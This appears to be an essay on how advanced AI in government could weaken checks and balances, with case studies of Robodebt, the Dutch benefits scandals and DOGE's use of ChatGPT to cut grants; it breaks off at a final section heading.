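# Checks and balances when governments use advanced AI: separation of powers, the rule of law and universal suffrage

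## What separated powers, the rule of law and the vote are meant to do

Constitutional democracies limit the people who govern them in three main ways. The separation of powers divides public power among a legislature that makes law, an executive that carries it out and courts that apply it; federations also divide it between national and state governments. The rule of law requires that public, general and stable rules bind those who govern, and that independent courts enforce them. Universal suffrage gives every adult citizen an equal vote. These safeguards depend on one another. Elections do little to limit a government that can jail its opponents without trial, and judges have difficulty restraining a government that sets their pay.

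Separated powers, the rule of law and the vote all took shape when every act of government needed people to perform it. Kings and presidents needed clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, and any of these could be slow to cooperate. Artificial intelligence (AI) is starting to change that. AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can already do some of the work of officials, and their developers aim to build systems that could do most of it. Whether the safeguards would survive such a change depends on what made them work, which the classic texts only partly explain.

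### Divided power

The doctrine of separated powers is usually associated with Montesquieu, a French nobleman and judge, although he did not invent it. Vile (1998), in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, traces much of Montesquieu's famous chapter on the doctrine to John Locke and English writers of the time, and credits him mainly with making the doctrine more prominent and giving the judiciary a larger place in it.

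In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu defined liberty as a person's peace of mind about their own safety, and argued that nobody can have it where the same person or body holds any two of the legislative, executive and judicial powers. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can enact tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over people's lives and liberty, and one who also holds executive power can behave like an oppressor. Having many rulers instead of one does not solve the problem. The Italian republics of the day gave all three powers to one body of magistrates, and Montesquieu thought their subjects less free than those of most European kings, who left the judging to others.

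In the same chapter, Montesquieu argued that the executive should command the army, since armies act more than they deliberate. This gave the executive the means to oppress everyone else, so he wanted the army to "consist of the people, and have the same spirit as the people". He proposed two ways to achieve this. The state could enlist men of some property for a year at a time, who would soon have to answer to their neighbours for what they had done. If it kept a standing army, the legislature should be able to disband it at will, and the soldiers should live among the population, without separate camps or barracks. Unlike a veto or a court ruling, this check depends on the soldiers' ties to other citizens, so it would disappear if machines replaced the soldiers.

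Forty years later, critics of the draft constitution of the United States objected that it mixed the three powers together. James Madison answered them in *The Federalist 47* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay to defend the draft. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* points out that Madison, like Montesquieu, defined tyranny as the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands, whether those of one person, a few or many. But he did not think that strictly separating the branches would prevent tyranny.

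Madison argued in *The Federalist 48* that marking the boundaries of each branch in a constitution is not enough, and he called such boundaries "parchment barriers". His evidence came from two American states. Virginia's constitution declared that nobody should exercise the powers of more than one branch, yet its judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living. Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that the legislature had in many instances decided rights that should have been left to the courts. The legislature was elected, but Jefferson still objected, writing that "An elective despotism, was not the government we fought for". In Pennsylvania, where the legislature was also elected, an official council reviewed its record in 1783 and 1784. The council found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury and had changed judges' salaries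 that the constitution required to be fixed.

Madison's remedy was to give each branch some control over the others, and to give its members a reason to use it. Later writers use the term "checks and balances" for these powers to block, review or remove. In *The Federalist 51* he asked that each branch have a will of its own, with as little say as possible over the appointment and pay of the others' members. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, and the interest of the office-holder must be tied to the rights of the office. A senator who wants influence will then defend the Senate's powers. Federalism adds a second layer, because the state and national governments watch each other and each is also divided into branches. Madison still called dependence on the people the primary control on government and the rest "auxiliary precautions".

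Two of Madison's assumptions fit the United States poorly today. He expected the legislature to encroach on the other branches, because it controlled the money and its powers were the least clearly defined, but worry now centres on the president. He also expected members of Congress to defend Congress. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes a Congress driven by partisanship, with little unity in defending its own powers. If legislators tie their ambition to a party led by the president, it no longer counteracts the president's.

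### Rules that bind the ruler

The rule of law is an older idea than Montesquieu's work and has been defined in different ways. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, trace the idea back to Aristotle and collect several definitions. In 1690, Locke called power arbitrary when it governs "without settled standing laws". In what has become a standard account, the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1944 that under the rule of law, government is bound by rules it has fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee with fair certainty how it will use its coercive powers and plan their lives accordingly. The World Bank's wider definition requires that the law bind the government itself, treat everyone equally, protect human dignity and make justice accessible to all.

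A cruel law that is published in advance and applied to everyone alike could satisfy Hayek's definition but would fail the World Bank's. If the government fined someone under a rule it published only after the person had acted, the fine would fail Hayek's definition too. Hayek's narrower definition is more useful here because it isolates the part that concerns rulers, which is whether officials can do something to a person that no existing rule allows.

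Neither definition explains why a ruler would comply. Hadfield and Weingast complain that most writing on the subject takes this for granted, by assuming either a government strong enough to punish offenders or a population that already likes to follow rules. A strong government is no help when it is the offender. They instead treat the rule of law as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no one gains by abandoning alone. Ordinary people do much of the enforcing by withdrawing cooperation from those who break the rules, and they can do this together only if they share a standard for what counts as a breach. On this account, the familiar virtues of good law, such as clarity, openness and stability, are useful because they help people share that standard.

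### The vote

Universal suffrage was the last of the three to develop, and it spread slowly. France elected its National Convention in 1792 on a vote open to nearly all men, dropped the principle in 1795 and restored it after the revolution of 1848. The colony of South Australia gave all men the vote in 1856, and Victoria and New South Wales followed within two years. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country where women could vote in parliamentary elections, though they could not yet stand as candidates. By the middle of the twentieth century women could vote in most democracies, but some were later. Swiss men rejected votes for women in a 1959 referendum and approved them in 1971, with 65.7% in favour. Universal suffrage still usually excludes children and non-citizens.

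In nearly all these cases, people who already had the vote decided whether to extend it to others, out of conviction or fear of revolt. People could also have the legal right to vote without being able to use it. Black men in the United States gained the vote in 1870, but after Reconstruction southern states kept most of them from using it until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Madison's point that written limits are not enough on their own therefore applies to the right to vote as much as to the division of powers.

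The vote can also conflict with the other safeguards, since a majority may want to override a court or a minority's rights. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, argue that majorities should accept such obstacles so that the constitution survives. The more an election winner can do to the losers, the more reason powerful losers have to support a coup or refuse to leave office. Limits on the winner lower the stakes, which makes it safer for both sides to let the votes decide. The argument is uncomfortable because it favours protecting groups with the power to wreck the constitution and applies less to groups without that power.

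### Why written limits bind at all

Court enforcement of the constitution, a common answer to Madison's problem, leaves open why a ruler would obey courts that have no army. The best-known answer to that question comes from the political scientist Barry Weingast, who argues that a constitution lasts when it is self-enforcing, meaning that those with the power to break it find it in their interest not to.

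*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A later article, *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), starts from a society of three: a sovereign who controls the government, and two citizens who can remove the sovereign only by acting together. A citizen who resists alone takes the risk and changes nothing, so each will resist only if fairly sure that the other will too. The sovereign can make this harder by robbing one citizen and sharing the proceeds with the other. Real societies have millions of citizens who disagree about what their rights are, and the sovereign has many more ways to divide them.

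A constitution helps people know when to act. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* (2010), describe its provisions as focal points, which are markers that people expect one another to recognise, just as two friends who lose each other in a city might both head for the main station. "The president's term ends on this date" is a good focal point because almost anyone can see when a president has ignored it. Where the text is vague, a court ruling can create a new focal point. To last, Mittal and Weingast add, a constitution must also protect what powerful groups value most, so that they do not turn to force out of fear, and be able to adapt when circumstances change. These conditions are hard to meet, and the median democracy, by the count they cite, lasts sixteen years.

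A small example makes the ruler's calculation visible. Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Let holding office be worth 10 to a ruler, and let a breach of the constitution, say ruling by decree, add 2. If citizens and officials mount a joint challenge, it removes the ruler with probability *p* and leaves nothing. Obeying the constitution yields 10 for certain. A breach yields 12 if the ruler survives it, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The breach therefore pays only if

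(1 − *p*) × 12 > 10,

that is, only if *p* is below 1/6, or about 17%. At *p* = 0.5 the breach is worth 6, so the ruler obeys and the limit holds. At *p* = 0.1 it is worth 10.8, and the limit fails although not a word of the constitution has changed.

The chance of removal needed to deter a breach depends on how much the ruler stands to gain from it. Suppose a ruler has only an even chance of winning the next election, so that obeying is worth 5, but could cancel the vote and keep the full 12. This ruler expects to gain from a breach whenever *p*, the chance of removal, is below 7/12, or about 58%. A 50% chance of removal is therefore too low to restrain this ruler, though it is ample to restrain the secure one. Rulers also act on their own estimates of *p*, which can be wrong. Some attempt a breach that is bound to fail, and the constitution then has to survive the attempt.

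For a challenge to succeed, people must learn of the breach, enough of them must act together before it is complete, and those whom the ruler sends to stop them must refuse. If each step has a probability of 0.8, given the one before, *p* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and the limit holds comfortably. If the chance of refusal alone falls to 0.15, *p* drops just below 0.1, so one weak step is enough to make the limit fail. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which applies Weingast's theory to government by algorithm, stresses the first step: resistance becomes possible only when citizens recognise a breach and agree that it is one.

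*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* disputes Weingast's theory that constitutional rules restrain rulers by coordinating the public. It objects that many states have had such rules without any effect on how their rulers behaved. The paper argues instead that administrators restrain rulers, who need them to carry out policy and so must stay within limits the administrators will accept. Both accounts can be partly true, since public protest and administrators' refusal to cooperate each make a breach of those limits more likely to fail. But if administrators provide the restraint, automating their offices removes it directly, whereas a government restrained by citizens at large could automate many offices before the limits on it failed.

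A self-enforcing constitution also does not protect everyone. An earlier paper by Mittal and Weingast, *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, finds that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on the issue of slavery, and that after the Civil War it became so again "for white males". Rulers respected the rights of people who had the power to punish them, while others had to wait until they gained that power or until people who had it took up their cause. This is the best reason to care whether citizens keep that power as well as their legal rights.

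### Does AI lower the odds of a successful challenge or raise them?

In the example, AI could lower *p* by replacing the people whose refusal made a challenge succeed, or raise it by helping citizens, courts and legislatures notice a breach and respond to it.

The argument that AI will weaken these checks starts from governments' dependence on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that this keeps all states tied to some degree to human interests. O'Keefe and colleagues examine what would change if AI systems did the work of the US executive branch. Human subordinates can refuse an unlawful order, out of conscience or because a later administration may prosecute them. AI systems face neither pressure, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.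 Human employees also leak, and the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light because insiders spoke up. A government will want AI systems that keep its secrets. AI can also act so fast that an unlawful programme does its harm before a court has time to stop it. These changes affect all three things the checks depend on: knowledge of the breach, time to act, and refusal.

There is some case for a rise, but it is weaker so far. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help citizens enforce their rights, help Congress draft a quick response to an abuse, or give courts expertise to match the executive's. They also ask whether governments' own systems could be designed to report to Congress automatically or comply with court orders. These are research questions that suggest possible remedies, not evidence that any of them works. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026)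 expects very capable AI both to strengthen and to undermine institutions that rest on the rule of law, because the same capacity to gather information and enforce rules can be used for either purpose.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It argues that a regime cannot appeal to an AI agent's loyalty or sense of honour, or put it in prison. It adds that if AI takes people's jobs, the regime will face a growing number of citizens with a grievance and free time. Both points have some force, but they don't fully support the prediction. An AI agent can carry out orders reliably without a sense of honour, if its makers succeed in building it that way. Angry citizens raise *p* only if they can still withhold something the ruler needs, and people who have lost their jobs to AI have less to withhold.

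Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger. It probably differs from one safeguard to the next, and the executive has a head start: O'Keefe and colleagues note that it can act as a unit and has more tasks to which it can apply AI than Congress or the courts do. What can be checked, case by case, is how a limit on government held or gave way and what it needed in order to hold. Four questions do most of that work:

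1. Which check acted? A court, a legislature, an election and a soldier's refusal can each stop a breach, and the one that gets the credit afterwards is sometimes not the one that did it.
2. How fast did it act? A ruling that arrives after the harm may compensate the victims and still fail to deter the next ruler.
3. Which people did it rely on? Behind most formal checks stand particular people who noticed, reported, refused or turned up.
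4. Could AI replace those people? If it could, a safeguard that held in the past may not hold again on the same terms.

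## Automated welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

During the 2010s the governments of Australia and the Netherlands used automated systems to look for welfare fraud and overpayments, and both demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. The systems were much simpler than advanced AI. Australia's did simple arithmetic on tax records, while the Dutch ones scored people for risk and officials then made the decisions. Independent courts, a free press and elected parliaments took several years to stop these practices in both countries. Official inquiries have since established in unusual detail who knew what during that time.

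### How Robodebt made false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" from July 2015 to November 2019. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on the amount. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Software spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. If this average was higher than the earnings reported for a fortnight, the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who could not show that the original report was right received a demand for repayment.

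Take someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and drew a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Suppose, to keep the rules simple, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Averaging gives 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights without work. At that income the benefit would have been

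500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The department would therefore claim an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The true debt is zero.

Income averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, analysed government data on benefit recipients and found that almost none had steady earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Whiteford wrote in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The scheme also covered tax years back to 2010–11, so people had to find payslips, sometimes five years old, to disprove a debt the department had inferred.

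The department collected the debts by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which approved the final settlement, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them paid a total of A$751 million.

### The checks on Robodebt

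Late in 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be lawful, because the statute required officials to look at what a person earned in each fortnight. In February 2015 ministers were briefed that the change would need legislation. By early March the draft proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, so parliament never voted on the change. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of the other department while they prepared the proposal.

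The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions for individuals, began to rule against averaging in 2016. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, then gave detailed reasons in five rulings. The minister Bill Shorten dates the first to 8 March 2017 in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but was not binding in later cases. The department could have appealed, but the appeal would have been public, and first-level rulings were not. It accepted the individual losses and kept using averaging. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt as saying the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the commission that she had never read one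 of the key rulings, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

By the end of 2016 the press was reporting many complaints, and in January 2017 the department paused the scheme to make improvements. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister in charge, had responded to the criticism by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage more of it, which the commission called an abuse of power. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it.

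Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 warning together with a new, more favourable legal opinion. They falsely said that the old warning concerned a different proposal, and withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have exposed this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's inquiry ended up protecting the scheme, because ministers could cite an independent finding in its favour.

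In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, which gives free legal help, brought two challenges to Robodebt in the Federal Court. The department cancelled the debt of the first challenger, Madeleine Masterton, which left the court little to decide, but the second, Deanna Amato, continued her case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone, and it agreed to court orders in Amato's favour. According to BTW Media, these were orders by consent in one person's case, not a ruling on the whole scheme after a trial. The government gave in once it expected to lose in public, so the court did not have to strike Robodebt down.

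### Compensation and blame

The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on 19 November 2019. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and began to return the money, and in June 2021 the court approved a settlement of a further A$112 million. The matter might have ended there if the government had not lost the May 2022 election. Its successor set up a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel people to testify and produce documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit them, publication of important tribunal rulings and a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman.

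The commission also released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Two claimants used them to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Most claimants can choose either a fixed payment, of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to a relative's death. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Robodebt, which was planned to save A$1.7 billion over five years, has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

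Individual officials have faced few consequences. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it. It took up the case only after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In a March 2026 report, it found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It referred no one for prosecution because it judged the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal case.

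### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost, but they must pay part of the bill themselves. The tax administration pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the account after the year ends. For years, if parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the entire year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and owed €1,000 of its own could lose the full €10,000 if it had receipts for only €900. If officials attributed the error to intent or gross negligence, they also refused the family a payment plan. The statute did not clearly require any of this, but the administration interpreted it that way, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed.

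Automation influenced which families came under scrutiny. From 2013 a statistical model built on past applications scored new ones for the risk of error, and officials checked the highest scores by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the data protection authority ruled that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also suspected some families without using a score. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. All these families then faced the all-or-nothing rule, however they had been selected, so a fairer model would have changed who was harmed but not reduced the debts.

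The Eindhoven parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, were among the first to raise the alarm. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the administration had treated the families too harshly and recommended compensation, which they waited more than two years to receive. Earlier that year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the administration, had concluded in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

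From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws uncovered how many other families had been treated the same way. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, kept asking ministers for documents. Leijten was in opposition, but Omtzigt's party was in the governing coalition, so his persistence is a counterexample to the worry that legislators will protect their party's ministers at parliament's expense. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, and later apologised for having kept to it so long.

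A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed all three branches: parliament for writing a harsh law, ministers and officials for how they applied it, and judges for upholding it. Prime minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 to take political responsibility. The ministers lost little by resigning, because an election was due in two months anyway and they stayed on as caretakers until a new cabinet took office, which Rutte also led.

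Nobody has a firm count of the victims. At the time of the resignation, the government estimated that there were about 26,000 affected parents, and it later recognised more than 40,000. But officials wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, each of whom received €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the newspaper NRC. If that is right, the first estimate was closer than the later count. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this error as well, and it delayed help for the real victims. The finance ministry will not ask for the money back.

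The Dutch recovery operation is still under way, led by Palmen, the minister who, as an adviser, wrote the memo that went unheeded in 2017. Its budget is heading towards €12 billion (NPO Radio 1, *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*). The foundation that most parents choose to assess their losses completes about 300 cases a month, but would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the operation's steps and deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

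### The SyRI judgment

While the childcare scandal was unfolding, a Dutch court stopped a different system on principle, without requiring proof of a false debt. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) linked records from municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and other bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes what the judges could find out about how it worked.

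Software matched the records under pseudonyms and gave points for each warning sign, such as a sudden rise in someone's bank balance. If the total passed a threshold, analysts at a government inspectorate looked at the case under the person's real name and could issue a "risk report". Agencies could use the report for up to 20 months, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned. It allowed the use of 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.

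A group of civil rights organisations and two private citizens sued the state in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they may test it against a treaty. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

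The court accepted that welfare fraud was costly enough to justify strong measures, that linking records was a legitimate way to look for it, and that SyRI did not at that time use deep learning, though the law would have allowed it. But the government had refused to disclose the risk model or its warning signs, even in court, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the government's claim that the model was a simple decision tree, or rule out that it singled out poor people and immigrants. That risk was real because the government had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods. No independent body reviewed projects before they began, either. On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government did not appeal.

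The ruling made the state bear the consequences of keeping SyRI secret. People cannot contest a risk report they do not know about, so a check that depends on victims' complaints would seldom have applied to SyRI. The case depended on organisations that could sue without showing that the system had flagged one of their members.

The Dutch parliament had been a weak check. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the government ran pilot projects for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. Parliament then passed the SyRI law without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority. Some legislators later had trouble remembering they had been involved.

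### Did the checks work?

The table shows the time from the first clear harm or use to the decision that ended the practice. The Dutch figures are minimums because the administration had reclaimed full benefits from some parents before 2014, and the government had tested forerunners of SyRI even earlier.

| System | First harm or use | Early warning that officials ignored | What ended it | Delay |
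|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Government lawyers, late 2014 | Court case and government retreat, November 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
| Childcare benefits | 2014 | Internal memo and Ombudsman, 2017 | Council of State, October 2019 | At least 5 years |
| SyRI | 2015 | Data protection authority, before the 2014 law | District court, February 2020 | About 5 years |

The checks arguably worked. All three practices ended, neither government defied a court, and both have paid large sums in compensation. The Australian claimants also reopened a court-approved settlement, using evidence from an inquiry that happened because voters had changed the government.

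The rule of law is meant to stop officials from taking money without legal authority, and by that measure the checks failed. About 381,000 Australians had paid before Robodebt was stopped. A refund does not undo a suicide or the debts people took on to pay, and the judge who approved the 2026 settlement wrote that no sum could be adequate. Officials considering a similar scheme today would also have little to fear, since nobody went to prison over Robodebt and taxpayers bear most of the cost of both scandals.

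Most of the delay came while people inside government knew of the problem but nobody with the power to stop it had both the facts and a reason to act. In Australia, tribunal members had the facts but could cancel only one debt at a time, and officials withheld the facts from the Ombudsman, who had a reason to act. The Dutch Council of State had the power to act all along but misread the law. Slow judges were not the main cause, since the SyRI case took under two years from summons to judgment and Robodebt ended about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice.

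### What faster automation would do

Robodebt ran for about 52 months and claimed unlawful debts from an average of about 8,300 people a month. A system ten times as fast would have reached all 433,000 people in just over five months, and the checks would have had to work ten times as fast to keep the number of victims the same. The tribunal could hardly have done this, because people first had to receive a demand, dispute it, lose an internal review and wait for a hearing. Courts would then have dealt mostly with compensation for harm already done.

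Each of these practices ended because a few legal aid lawyers, two members of parliament and a handful of journalists spent years on it. If a government automated fifty programmes at once, the same people could not follow them all. Both governments also backed down when they lost, but a president who used automated enforcement against political opponents might not.

AI could also shorten the delay. A legal aid office with good software could compare thousands of demands and find an error common to all of them that individual claimants could not see. An ombudsman could test a system directly instead of relying on officials' descriptions of it. Both would need access to the rules and the data, which the Dutch state denied even to a court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments make their algorithms available to independent experts, but this would help only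 if those experts have the time and money to examine them.

People inside government are harder to replace. The Australian lawyers and Palmen failed to stop what they warned about, but their memos later showed that officials had been warned, and the new Australian settlement is based largely on such documents. AI systems doing the same work might not have written any memos unless their designers had required them to record legal doubts and send these to someone outside the department.

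As another remedy, the royal commission recommended that the benefits agency not start or continue collecting a debt while the person disputes it. A slow tribunal would then delay payment to the government instead of leaving the claimant out of pocket, however fast the software sends out demands. The rule would not help people who trust or fear the letter and pay without disputing the debt. The recommendation also makes an exception where a statute expressly allows collection, so parliament could remove the protection by passing such a statute.

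## AI in the US executive branch since 2025

Robodebt and SyRI ran on simple software, but since January 2025 US officials have used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to help choose which grants and contracts to cut. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was not legally a department, handled much of this work. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on the first day of his second term. The businessman Elon Musk was its public leader, and it placed small teams inside existing agencies.

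### What DOGE used AI for

The fullest evidence comes from a lawsuit over the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars and writers. DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of NEH grants and asked whether each one "relate[d] at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to the court opinion quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*. One of the projects labelled as DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The staff copied ChatGPT's reasons into the list of grants to terminate and, CBS News reports, never looked at the applications. Termination notices sent in early April 2025 cancelled over $100 million that Congress had appropriated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

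In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. She held that they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority from Congress to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted in Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*). Her ruling makes it harder for the government to blame software for such decisions, but it depended on DOGE staff admitting under oath how they had used ChatGPT.

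At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that used an AI model to label contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. The program flagged more than 2,000, according to GIJN, and sometimes grossly inflated their value. The department says it has cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but ProPublica could match only about two dozen of these to the program's list, so nobody outside the department knows how many it cancelled because of the AI. Lavingia admitted to ProPublica that the program had flaws and said he had expected other people to check its results.

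There is less evidence about how DOGE used AI on staff emails. In January 2025 the administration sent federal employees a message titled "Fork in the Road", which offered them a way to resign with months of pay. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, says that DOGE sorted the replies with Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. He adds that DOGE later asked employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whether these were critical to their agency's mission. It is unclear what DOGE did with the results.

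Slides leaked to the press in July 2025 described an AI tool to sort about 200,000 federal regulations and a proposal to scrap roughly half of them. According to the slides, the housing department had already tried the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations.

### Data, lawsuits and job cuts

DOGE wanted to look for fraud and waste in records that agencies had kept separate. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and share unclassified data with one another, and in April the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of some people facing deportation. Unions and state governments sued to keep DOGE out of the most sensitive systems. Several relied on the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids an agency to disclose personal records without consent but makes an exception for its own employees who need them for their work.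 Much of the argument was therefore about whether DOGE's staff counted as agency employees and which records they needed.

District judges at first restricted DOGE's access in three of the main cases, but none of these orders kept it out for more than four months:

- **Social Security records.** A judge in Maryland barred DOGE from records that identified individuals. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the order while the case continued, with three justices dissenting.
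- **Treasury, education and personnel records.** An appeals court suspended a similar order in April 2025 and overturned it in August by two votes to one.
- **Treasury payment systems.** A judge in New York relaxed the order there in stages during the spring of 2025, once DOGE's staff had gone through training and vetting.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told the Maryland court. It said that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that one of them had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to use voter data to overturn election results in some states. The Supreme Court had restored DOGE's access seven months earlier without knowing this.

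The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the Treasury's payment systems later still. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) describes one DOGE employee who in early 2025 could view and copy data in three of the systems. For a time, the employee could also change or delete data in one system by mistake, but GAO found no sign of changes. The Treasury had put in place only five of the 14 safeguards the auditors checked.

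The government was also losing staff. The head of its personnel office said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left during the year and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of roughly one in ten. AI had not taken over their work, but some agencies are now trying to fill the gap with it. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT security at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in charge of each AI task "untenable", because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would still give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. A senior adviser at the border agency disagreed and wanted to keep people involved.

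### What the official counts show

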